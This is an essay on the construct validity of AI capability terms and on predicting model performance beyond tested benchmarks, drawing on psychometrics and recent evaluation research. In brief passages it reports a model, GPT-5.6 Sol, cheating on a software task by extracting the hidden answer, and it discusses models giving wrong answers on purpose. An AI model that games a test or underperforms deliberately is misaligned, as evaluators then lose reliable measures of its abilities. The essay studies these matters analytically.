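An index comes with an equation that shows which results it summarises. When someone says that a model "reasons" or "understands", nothing shows which results the word summarises, or whether it summarises results at all. One way to find out is to ask the speaker what could still make the statement false if every recorded score stayed the same. A speaker who can't name anything is using the word as a summary, whatever it suggests to listeners. A speaker who answers "the way the model gets its answers" is using a hypothetical construct, and one who answers only "its results on some other tasks" is relying on an untested law.

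### Six words and what could make them false

Coding ability is the plainest case. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark in which a model gets a question in ordinary English and a database's structure, and has to write the query that answers the question. A customer who says the model is good at this usually means that its queries work, and doesn't care how it writes them. Faulty marking could make the statement false, but then the scores would be wrong too.

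"Planning" is less clear. Suppose a model gets out of 95 mazes in 100. It could have achieved that score by working out a route before it moved, or by keeping the wall on its right at every step, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected and requires no looking ahead. "Plans well" is true in both cases if it means "gets out of mazes", but false of the wall-follower if it means looking ahead.

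A common test of "reasoning" is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems scored one point for each exactly correct final answer. Bean and colleagues suggest that a definition of such a term should also say what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. This exclusion makes reasoning a hypothetical construct, because a model that had memorised the answers would get the same score as one that reasoned. Models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar questions, probably because some of the original ones had got into their training data. Redefining reasoning as success on new problems would make the term a summary of a law again, but the law would cover more cases and be more likely to be wrong.

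Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand behaviour as the result of mental states such as beliefs. In one benchmark, models read invented conversations among several people and answer questions about what each participant believes. A model might answer by applying a rule that people know whatever they were in the room to hear. The scores don't show whether using such a rule counts as theory of mind, which is much the same question as whether a chimpanzee that avoids detection is thinking about a competitor's mind.

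"Understanding" has an unusually wide range of uses. "The model understands French" may mean only that it gives sensible replies in French. The philosopher John Searle used the word in a much stricter sense in his 1980 thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that Chinese speakers accept his written answers. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. In this sense, a model could pass every test that anyone could set and still not understand. A critic who uses the word this way should say what evidence would count besides behaviour.

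A "world model" is supposed to be something inside an AI model that represents how the world is arranged, so anyone who says a model has one is claiming that such a thing exists. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave valid turn-by-turn directions nearly every time. When they closed one per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67 per cent. The model didn't have the sort of map that lets a driver find a way round a closed street, though somebody who had seen only the first result might well have said that it had a map of the city.

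| Word | What could make the claim false while the scores stayed the same | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Nothing, if the speaker means only that the programs work | Summary term |
| Planning | The model chose each step by a local rule | Summary term for success at such tasks; hypothetical construct for looking ahead |
| Reasoning | The model had memorised the answers | Usually a hypothetical construct |
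| Theory of mind | The model followed a rule about who was present | Hypothetical construct |
| Understanding | Nothing, if it means giving sensible replies; otherwise the lack of whatever the speaker thinks understanding requires | Both, sometimes in the same paragraph |
| World model | The model had learned common sequences and had no internal map | Hypothetical construct |

Even the summary terms in the table are seldom intervening variables in the strict sense, because hardly anyone who says "good at coding" could state the relation it summarises. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is more careful, and defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. A capability is then only a regularity in results. One failed item doesn't count as a missing capability, since the wording may have been ambiguous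 or the marking program may have misread the answer. People must still decide which items are similar, and a model's results on next month's items may not follow the pattern.

### Programs called UNDERSTAND

Computer scientists had a version of this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommends calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether one can convince anybody that it carries out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial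 Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

This is close to replacing Tolman's "demand" with "Oink", but the problem is worse in a program. Tolman had to define demand by the hours since feeding, whereas a programmer can label any code UNDERSTAND without changing how it runs.

Engineers train modern language models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody writes a loop called UNDERSTAND into them. The hopeful names are now given to tests and settings. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's "reasoning effort" setting controls roughly how much intermediate text the model produces before it acts. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with this setting at "none" than at "low". This result is puzzling if the setting adds reasoning, but less so if it adds text that may or may not help.

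Descriptions of tests have also grown more ambitious over time, a change that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) trace in *Position*. The people who made early image collections such as MNIST and ImageNet called them "datasets" or "databases" for checking accuracy. With MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the creators wanted to measure knowledge that models had picked up in training. The creators of its successor, MMLU-Pro, later described MMLU and two other tests as benchmarks for "general intelligence", though the creators of those tests had never said so.

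Calling MMLU a test of intelligence doesn't change its questions, but it lets people explain a high score by saying that the model is intelligent, and then expect the model to be good at things MMLU doesn't cover. Kearns finds the same habit in research on language models generally, where people take a good score on mathematics problems to show a general capability for mathematical reasoning. If a writer had to say "the model does well on Test 34 because it has a lot of G0034", readers would immediately ask what G0034 was and how the writer knew the model had it.

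### How 445 benchmarks define what they measure

Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers say what their benchmarks are about. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed the list using keywords and a language model. 29 experts then chose and reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Reasoning was the most common subject, accounting for 18.5 per cent of the papers.

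Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about two papers in five gave a definition that most people in the field would accept. A contested definition is still useful, because readers learn more from it about what the benchmark's creators meant than they would from the word "reasoning" alone.

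Of the papers, 53.4 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did. The reviewers accepted even a remark that the tasks came from real programming work, or that the design captured what users want. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16 per cent used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results.

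These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .52, where 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" must have been especially hard. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, only large errors by the reviewers would overturn the main finding, that many researchers publish a test without saying clearly what it is meant to measure or why it measures that.

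GSM8K's creators described both the problems and the ability they had in mind, and said that the difficulty lay in reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning. In their review, Bean and colleagues accept it as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity from people who move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning". A model might fail because it misread a question or made an arithmetic error. Testing each of those skills separately would show how much of the score was left for reasoning to explain.

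### Capabilities behind the scores

Some writers think that AI evaluators should look for what underlies test scores, and should say so. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes reporting a system's test performance from measuring the underlying factors that make systems do better or worse. He calls these factors capabilities and classes them as hypothetical constructs, citing MacCorquodale and Meehl.

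Burden mainly argues that a score depends on which tasks are in the test. Suppose a system solves every maze up to ten squares wide and none that are wider. It scores 80 per cent on a test with eight small mazes and two large ones, but 30 per cent on a test with three small ones and seven large ones, even though its ability hasn't changed. A tester who reports "ten squares" describes the system itself and tells users which mazes to give it. This matters to Burden because he thinks the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will behave in use, where nobody can try every combination of tasks beforehand.

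He expects the objection that this turns an abstraction into a thing. He answers that science does this all the time, for example with gravity and motivation, and that it is a mistake only when the construct lacks support. That support consists of a shared understanding of the term, a justified theory behind it, and evidence that the test measures it in the subjects and situations that matter. An intelligence test that works well for people is of little use for dogs, because they can't read the questions.

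The requirement for evidence seems right, but Burden applies "hypothetical construct" too widely. He defines hypothetical constructs as explanatory factors that people can't observe, whereas MacCorquodale and Meehl asked whether a term has meaning beyond the observed laws. Anyone can read the size of the largest maze a system reliably solves, one of Burden's examples, from a table of results. If the law relating maze size to success is true, nothing about this quantity can be false, so it is an intervening variable. So is another of Burden's examples, an object's centre of mass, which is an average of the positions of its parts.

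The two kinds of capability need different evidence. A tester can check "ten squares" by running more mazes. Burden mentions "efficient exploration ability" as a possible factor behind success in mazes. If that means something the system would also use in a warehouse, running more mazes won't be enough to check it.

### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from how philosophers analyse human abilities. On their view, roughly, a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Burden describes this view as broadly similar to his own, and says a model counts as trying when its output is best described as directed at the task.

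The condition deals with a common problem in testing. A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to "What is 17 × 24?" with three more questions, as though it were completing a worksheet. That response would be marked wrong, but the model wasn't doing the multiplication. If someone shows it a few solved examples first, it may answer 408. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, only the second response is much evidence about its arithmetic.

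In this sense, a model can multiply if it would get the right answer when it tried. A capability defined by such a conditional belongs with solubility and resistance, which MacCorquodale and Meehl treated as intervening variables. The conditional doesn't mention any mechanism, but it covers attempts that nobody has made, so it is a law that someone could test further.

Whether a model "tried" is harder to observe than whether sugar is in water. If testers judge trying from the output alone, both halves of the conditional are observable and the capability term remains a summary of observations. But a wrong answer can look the same whether the model couldn't do the sum or gave a wrong answer on purpose. Testers who separate these cases by what happened inside the model are treating trying, not the capability, as a hypothetical construct.

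GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon can depend heavily on whether Sol was trying to do the software task when it cheated by extracting the hidden answer. If it wasn't trying, the run isn't evidence about its capability, and METR should leave it out. If it was trying and took a forbidden route, the run looks more like a failure, and counting such runs as failures makes Sol's time horizon much shorter. Applying the conditional requires METR to determine whether Sol was trying, but the conditional doesn't provide a way to do so.

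Philosophers have found cases where this sort of conditional gives the wrong result. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) discusses C. B. Martin's example of a wire connected to a device he called an "electro-fink". The wire can conduct electricity, but the device makes it go dead whenever something touches it. So the wire has the disposition to conduct, though it wouldn't conduct if anyone connected it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact.

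Testers sometimes train a model further to get it to attempt a task. The extra training may reveal an ability the model already had, or it may teach the ability. After fifty examples, it is often more plausible that the model already had the ability, but after fifty thousand, it may be more plausible that the training taught it. The model succeeds in either case, so testers can't tell from its success alone whether it had the ability before the extra training.

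Barack and Jaegle regard intelligence, too, as a disposition to perform tasks. They don't identify it with a mechanism, because people's brains can differ, sometimes dramatically, without the people differing in intelligence, and a neural network might match a person at some task by quite different means. But they argue that the disposition doesn't belong to the agent alone. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do so separately. On this view, Astra's scores under the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses belong to two different systems, each made up of Astra and a harness. The phrase "if Astra tried" would then be incomplete unless the harness was specified.

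### Must the capability exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, would require more than a true conditional. By their definition, GSM8K measures reasoning only if models have an attribute of reasoning and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. If one model outscores another because it saw more of the answers in training, the test isn't measuring reasoning in that comparison, however well its scores correlate with those of other tests.

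In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that people who use statistical models with latent variables are already committed to treating those variables as real, because the models cannot be interpreted consistently otherwise. They add that such a model describes differences between people, not a process within any one of them. Likewise, differences in reasoning could explain why one AI model outscores another without explaining how either arrived at a particular answer.

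In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks that Borsboom's causal account of validity asks too much of language models. He argues that it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to *possess* reasoning rather than just behave as reasoners do, and the search for such things inside models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Borsboom's followers could conclude that nobody may measure a model's capabilities, but Freiesleben finds this overly restrictive, since people find capability words useful for describing and predicting what models do. If they instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself, they lose the causal claim, because a model's success on one kind of test doesn't cause its success on another.

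The charge that Borsboom and colleagues' definition is too restrictive seems overstated. Under it, people can still report scores, rank models and predict one score from another. They only have to stop saying that a test measures reasoning until they have grounds for thinking that reasoning is present and affects the results. A company choosing a model to answer customers' letters would lose very little. Freiesleben's third objection is stronger. A summary of behaviour can't cause that behaviour, so anyone who wants capabilities to explain scores must use "capability" to mean something other than the scores.

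### Meaning without reference

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. Borsboom complains that a place in a network gives a term *meaning* but not *reference* (a real thing that the term picks out). Freiesleben accepts this description but thinks meaning is enough for now.

His procedure starts with the network. Researchers list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or judging a syllogism, and state how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. They then build a benchmark for each task and define a model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its results. Across many models, reasoning scores should, for instance, rise with working memory and have no relation to emotional intelligence. If the correlations differ, researchers must change either the benchmarks or the network.

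This would be a large improvement on most of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review, since people would know in advance which results would count against their claims. It also goes beyond the usual check of whether a new test of intelligence agrees with older ones. Sühr and colleagues point out that if the older tests didn't measure intelligence, agreement with them is evidence against the new one.

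Whether it is enough for a word like "reasoning" to have a meaning depends on what people want to do with the word. If a model scores 90 on sequences, 80 on syllogisms and 40 on planning, its reasoning score is 70 with equal weights. This score groups observed results, so by the 1948 conditions it is an intervening variable, with some predicted correlations added. People can use it to make forecasts about similar models. But saying that the model did well on syllogisms because its reasoning is good explains the syllogism score by an average that includes it.

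A network with only a few relations also fails to single out one construct. For example, the amount of mathematical text in a model's training data might rise with its working-memory score but be unrelated to its emotional intelligence. It would then fit Freiesleben's example as well as reasoning does. He replies to this kind of objection that testers can build much richer networks because they can give the same model hundreds of further tasks, which psychologists can't do with people. More relations would exclude more rivals, but they would help less where the correlations come from companies' choices about training.

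A developer who trains a model on syllogisms, hoping to improve its planning, is like the school that gives a boy English lessons to improve his French. A correlation between the two results isn't enough to show that this will work. It would help to know that an attribute of the kind Borsboom and colleagues require affected both results, and that the training would improve it.

Freiesleben draws a modest conclusion. If causes of the right kind exist, they should produce the expected correlations, so the correlations are at least a necessary condition for such causes. Even if no such causes exist, a good fit still gives "partial justification" for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. That seems fair for describing and forecasting behaviour, but it doesn't justify the causal claim people usually add, that a model behaves as it does because it has the capability named.

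### Starting from theories of the human mind

Freiesleben would take the first network from theories of human cognition. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities, arranges them in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory was not designed for language models and expects that it may need changing. But he thinks a mature theory is a better starting point than none, and that using it keeps "reasoning" close to what listeners will take the word to mean.

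Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for AI instead of using human ones. They compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They call it an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with, to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the same human trait without checking that the test works in the same way.

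Their example from personality testing shows how easily this can happen. People rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, and average scores in one large sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Many questionnaires include reversed statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the first statement and, after reversal, 1 on the second. Its average is 3, which is within the human range, so the comparison was unlikely to count against the claim that the model had a personality.

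A better check looks at how each answer depends on the trait. In a simple version,

answer to item *i* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *αᵢ* is the item's starting point, *λᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and *εᵢ* is everything else. Psychologists speak of *measurement invariance* when two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. For people, *λ* is positive for "talkative" and negative for "quiet". Among models that differ mainly in how readily they agree with things, the answers to both would rise together. The questionnaire would then be measuring agreeableness towards questionnaires, or something of the sort, and not extraversion.

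The same worry applies to reasoning. Someone who can solve a word problem about Anna's apples can usually still solve it when the name is changed to Boris. Kearns cites studies in which similarly small changes shifted models' scores drastically. A score of 90 per cent on the original problems is therefore better evidence of how a person will do on the altered ones than of how a model will.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sühr and colleagues also say that if researchers use a human word such as "intelligence" for a machine, the claim has to make sense within the networks that psychologists have established for people. Freiesleben could accept that with little change. Sühr and colleagues add that there may be better words to use. Trust and anxiety may be meaningless for language models, and some of the ways models differ from one another may have no human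 counterpart and no name yet.

Freiesleben's argument from ordinary meaning can also work against him. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to keep track of what it read a moment ago, because people who reason well generally can. He mentions studies suggesting that models can have very high reasoning scores and very low working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first when faced with such a mismatch. That is sensible while benchmarks are as poor as Bean and colleagues found, but someone who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out if the human pattern didn't hold for models. It seems safer to use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a source of predictions to test on models than as a reason to describe them in its vocabulary.

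Both proposals also need a population of models, since correlations and tests of invariance compare many test-takers. Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody knows what the right population is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are adapted from a few originals. If a hundred of them are slightly altered copies of one model that happens to be good at both syllogisms and planning, the two abilities will look more closely related than they would if every developer had built a model from scratch.

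## Predicting performance beyond the tested tasks

Suppose researchers settle all of this, and a model's "reasoning" score becomes a faithful summary of its results on number sequences, syllogisms and planning problems. A law firm then asks whether the model can find the risky clauses in a contract, which nobody has tested. If the score is a pure summary term, a short argument suggests that it gives the firm no answer:

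1. A pure summary term implies only what the laws it abbreviates imply.
2. Those laws relate results on the tested kinds of task, and reading contracts is not one of them.
3. So the term by itself implies nothing about reading contracts.

The model may still do well, and the firm could reasonably prefer the higher-scoring of two models. But any good reason for that preference must come from something other than the score. The two theorists who disagreed about how a drug would affect Hull's rats likewise needed grounds beyond the equation for habit strength, which has no variable for drugs.

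### Doesn't induction already cover new tasks?

MacCorquodale and Meehl took induction for granted, so someone who uses an intervening variable is already allowed to apply it to rats that nobody has timed. One could object that a tester should be allowed to do the same with AI models and contracts.

The trouble is that induction doesn't determine which law to extend. If a model solves 150 of 200 school mathematics problems, its results support all of these:

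- It solves about three quarters of school mathematics problems.
- It solves about three quarters of problems whose answer is a single number.
- It solves about three quarters of problems that take a good student five minutes.

A chemistry problem with a numerical answer falls under the second generalisation but not the first. A five-minute question about a contract falls only under the third. Someone can trust induction completely and still not know which generalisation to believe. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that any set of past cases fits many generalisations that conflict about future ones.

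Predicting how rats would behave in untested cases seemed easy because experimenters already had a good idea of which cases were similar. After decades of work with laboratory rats, they knew, for instance, that the colour of the cage seldom mattered much. People who test language models have less experience of this kind, and some of it has been discouraging. For example, changing a name in an arithmetic problem has changed the results.

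A better version of the objection uses a law containing a variable that untested tasks also have, such as the time a person would need. The law can then predict how well the model will do on a contract that takes a lawyer two hours, even if nobody has tried the model on it, so premise 2 is no longer true. Much of the research on predicting AI performance uses this approach. Its predictions for contracts depend on the assumption that nothing else about them affects the model's performance.

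### Three licences for a prediction

A prediction about an untested task can be justified in three ways. The tested tasks may be a sample from a larger set that includes the untested one, a fitted law may continue to hold, or the system may have a stated property that implies the result. These justifications need different evidence and fail in different ways.

Sampling requires the least theory. If the firm draws 200 contracts at random from its own files and the model handles 150 properly, the firm can expect a similar rate on the rest without knowing what makes a contract difficult.

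This fails when the future tasks are a different mixture. Suppose that 80 per cent of the firm's contracts are leases, of which the model handles 85 per cent, and the others are loan agreements, of which it handles 35 per cent:

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75

If the firm takes on a bank as a client and half of its contracts become loan agreements, the expected rate falls to 60 per cent. The firm can work this out in advance because it has results for both kinds of contract. It can't do so for shipping contracts if its sample contained none.

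General-purpose models make fair sampling especially hard because users can combine tasks as they like. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through Latin poetry, and points out that the number of test items needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

A fitted law can predict performance beyond the tested tasks, but several laws may fit the same results. Suppose the model handles 90 per cent of five-page contracts, 80 per cent of ten-page ones and 70 per cent of fifteen-page ones. A straight line fits these results exactly and predicts complete failure at fifty pages. A curve like METR's, in which each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2.25, gives 90, 80 and 71 per cent. With ordinary amounts of data, this curve fits just as well, but it predicts 38 per cent at fifty pages.

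To choose between the line and the curve, the firm needs results on contracts that differ from the old ones in the way the new ones will. Testing them on a random tenth of the old contracts, set aside beforehand, isn't enough, because both would predict those contracts well. A law can also fail because something its author left out has changed, such as the temperature of a filament or the kind of task used to measure a time horizon.

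A stated property can support a prediction before anyone has results of the kind predicted. Maxwell, for example, predicted the friction of thin air from the motion of molecules. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of sums with three-digit numbers right. It might add column by column and carry, or it might recall sums from its training data, which is conceivable because there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If it adds by column and is equally reliable at each, it should get about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰) of thirty-digit sums right, whereas if it recalls sums, it should get almost none right.

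The score fits both explanations, so the tester would need other evidence that the model works by columns. That evidence might come from the pattern of its mistakes, such as forgotten carries, or from its activations. The prediction could still fail if the model works by columns but loses its place in long numbers. Calling the model "good at arithmetic" doesn't help, because that is true under either explanation.

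### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Some AI benchmarks imitate paid work, and a company choosing a model would like to know whether scores on these benchmarks provide any information that a general index doesn't. Zhu tested this in two ways, with results that seem to conflict. His snapshot of a public leaderboard has 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them "economic". One of these four, GDPval, compares models' work on professional tasks, and another has models carry out multi-step banking procedures. Both of Zhu's tests use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

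To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with random numbers in a table of the same size. The strongest factor in the real data accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while the strongest in random data seldom exceeds 1.79. The second strongest accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can produce. By this rule, only one factor was worth keeping, and the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

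For the predictive test, he removed one economic benchmark at a time and summarised the other eleven by either their average or three factors. He then fitted a formula to four fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the remaining fifth's scores on the removed benchmark. He repeated this until each fifth had been held out once.

The plain average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. On a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), from about 0.22 to 0.19. So the other benchmarks held some information about economic scores that their average lost, though the structural test had supported keeping only one factor.

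These findings are compatible, because a second dimension can be too weak to stand out from noise and still improve predictions slightly. Conversely, the leading factor accounted for most of the variation that the benchmarks shared, but it explained only 11 per cent of the variation in economic scores when Zhu used it alone. A factor's share of the variation is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict.

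The advantage of three factors over the average also depended on the method. Three factors predicted better with two kinds of linear formula but worse with two methods based on decision trees, where they raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear formulas because they predicted better overall, which is reasonable, since tree methods have to estimate a lot from fewer than a hundred examples. Still, "several capabilities predict better than one" oversimplifies this result.

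Zhu based his predictions on fitted formulas, which held only within narrow limits. He fitted each formula to other models' scores on the same benchmark it was meant to predict. For the law firm, this would be like having the results of about seventy-seven other models on its contracts and predicting the result of one more. The other three economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four at once would have been a sharper test, but he did not run it. His results therefore support predictions about further models on tasks that other models have already tried, but not about how any model would perform on an untried kind of task.

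Kearns also tested predictions, using the leaderboard data in which he had looked for a general factor. His capability estimates, which allow for measurement error, predicted performance on held-out tasks more accurately than estimates from an earlier method that tries to account for all the variation in the scores. He attributes the difference partly to the earlier method fitting noise in the observed benchmarks, which Akaike's criterion is meant to guard against.

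### When the models change

A law about AI models also has to hold when companies change how they build them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they used earlier models to fit a curve relating the computing power used in initial training to the score that only the best models at that level of computing power reach. They then checked the curves on later models.

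A curve meant to lie above 95 per cent of models misses by one percentage point if, for example, 94 per cent of later models fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the curves missed by less than two points. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding the earlier limit, so anyone relying on that curve would have underestimated what a given amount of computing power could achieve.

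The curve left out whatever made later models better at mathematics without more initial training. Zhang and colleagues intend their curves to describe what is attainable with the methods available at the time, so for them a change in that limit is a finding as well as a failure. But the curve can't show whether a benchmark will behave like the four stable ones or like mathematics, so a developer who wants to use it for next year's models has to guess.

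In such cases the score may leave out useful information. Once a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that leading models get nearly everything right, two models can have the same score even though one is much more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to distinguish such models by how they solve problems. A judge compared pairs of transcripts of models' work, and the researchers used its judgements to predict the capability of 16 later models in four domains.

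These predictions beat the baseline. The log of the likelihood they gave to a model's true capability was higher by 0.68 on average, or nearly twice the likelihood if the logarithm is natural. Predictions based on simple features such as answer length did not do significantly better than the baseline, so the judge was probably responding to something in the work itself. A score of 100 per cent cannot capture this information, although the transcripts are as observable as the score. A fitted law again justifies the predictions, this time by relating a judge's preferences to later results. It held for newer models without anyone having to say what the judge had noticed.

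### Rating what a question demands

A law that predicts success on new tasks, as well as by new models, needs variables that apply to any task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Most of them rate the demand for an ability, such as logical reasoning, or a kind of knowledge, such as social science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

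Two of the scales rate features that make a question harder or easier without involving a particular ability. One rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised common ones. The other rates its volume. For example, if a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95 per cent of the time, and a mark is given only when all ten are right, it will get the mark about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at the mark would think the question required more mathematics than it does. A further rating, outside the 18, records how hard the answer is to guess.

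Zhou and colleagues had a language model use the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and they checked its ratings against human ratings. They ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

To measure the predictions they used a statistic called AUROC. If one picks at random a question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the program had given the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score, since that assigns every question the same probability. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions, and another program to predict it from *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. These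 are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Trained language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predicting new questions from familiar tasks requires only the sampling licence, and all three methods did well at it, with the word vectors nearly as good as the ratings. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the word vectors were slightly worse than guessing. Their score for GPT-4o was 0.398, which means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, they more often than not gave the higher probability of success to the one it got wrong. The program had presumably learned which words went with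 hard questions in the benchmarks it was trained on, and this didn't carry over. Testing it on more questions from the same tasks could not have revealed the problem.

The law based on ratings also weakened, but less. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons. The new benchmarks combine demands differently, so the program often had to predict for combinations it had rarely seen. There were also too few very difficult questions to show where the best models fail. They hypothesize that more varied questions would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones.

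The program's probabilities were more dependable than its ranking. When it gave a set of questions a 70 per cent chance of success, the model usually got about 70 per cent of them right. On average, the predicted and actual success rates differed by one percentage point for familiar tasks and about four for unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with twelve for the trained language model. A user deciding whether to trust a model with a thousand questions might care more about accurate probabilities than about which questions it will miss.

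Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the same research, gives a more impressive figure of about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and mentions unfamiliar tasks in the same passage. In the 2025 version of the paper, the AUROC for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks. If the 88 per cent comes from there, it is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not a percentage of correct predictions. A percentage would also need to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71 per cent of the time.

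Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model should fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. They call this kind of explanation causal.

But the program that made the predictions used the ratings of the questions and the record of successes, not the four or eighteen abilities. It would have made the same predictions if someone had renamed "logical reasoning" as "column 7". The names help extend the law to new tasks, because a rater needs to know what logical reasoning is to rate a new question for it. But the law's success isn't yet evidence that a lack of logical reasoning *causes* a model to fail. To test that, one could train a model until only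 its logical reasoning ability rose, then see whether it passed the questions it had been predicted to fail for lack of that ability.

The held-out tasks are also fairly similar to the others. Zhou and colleagues held out whole benchmarks, but all of them consist of written questions, and only a modest number of these are about acting in a changing situation. They also left navigation, images and robots out of the scales. Contracts are text, so the law firm might learn something by rating its contracts for their demands. But it would be relying on the least certain row of the table, and perhaps on combinations of demands that no benchmark contains.

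### Why exams work on people

A student who answers ten well-chosen questions about supply and demand gets credit for understanding it, and teachers expect the student to apply the idea to new problems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is justified because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a good exam has questions that catch each of them.

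They use the haiku as an example. The usual English rule is three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people make only two mistakes about it, thinking either that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three short lines will do. Then an examiner could show a student a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables and ask whether it is a haiku. Only a student who knew the right rule would say no, so one question would be enough to test whether the student knew it.

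In their notation, an interpretation *f* gives 1 to everything it counts as an instance of the concept and 0 to everything else, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

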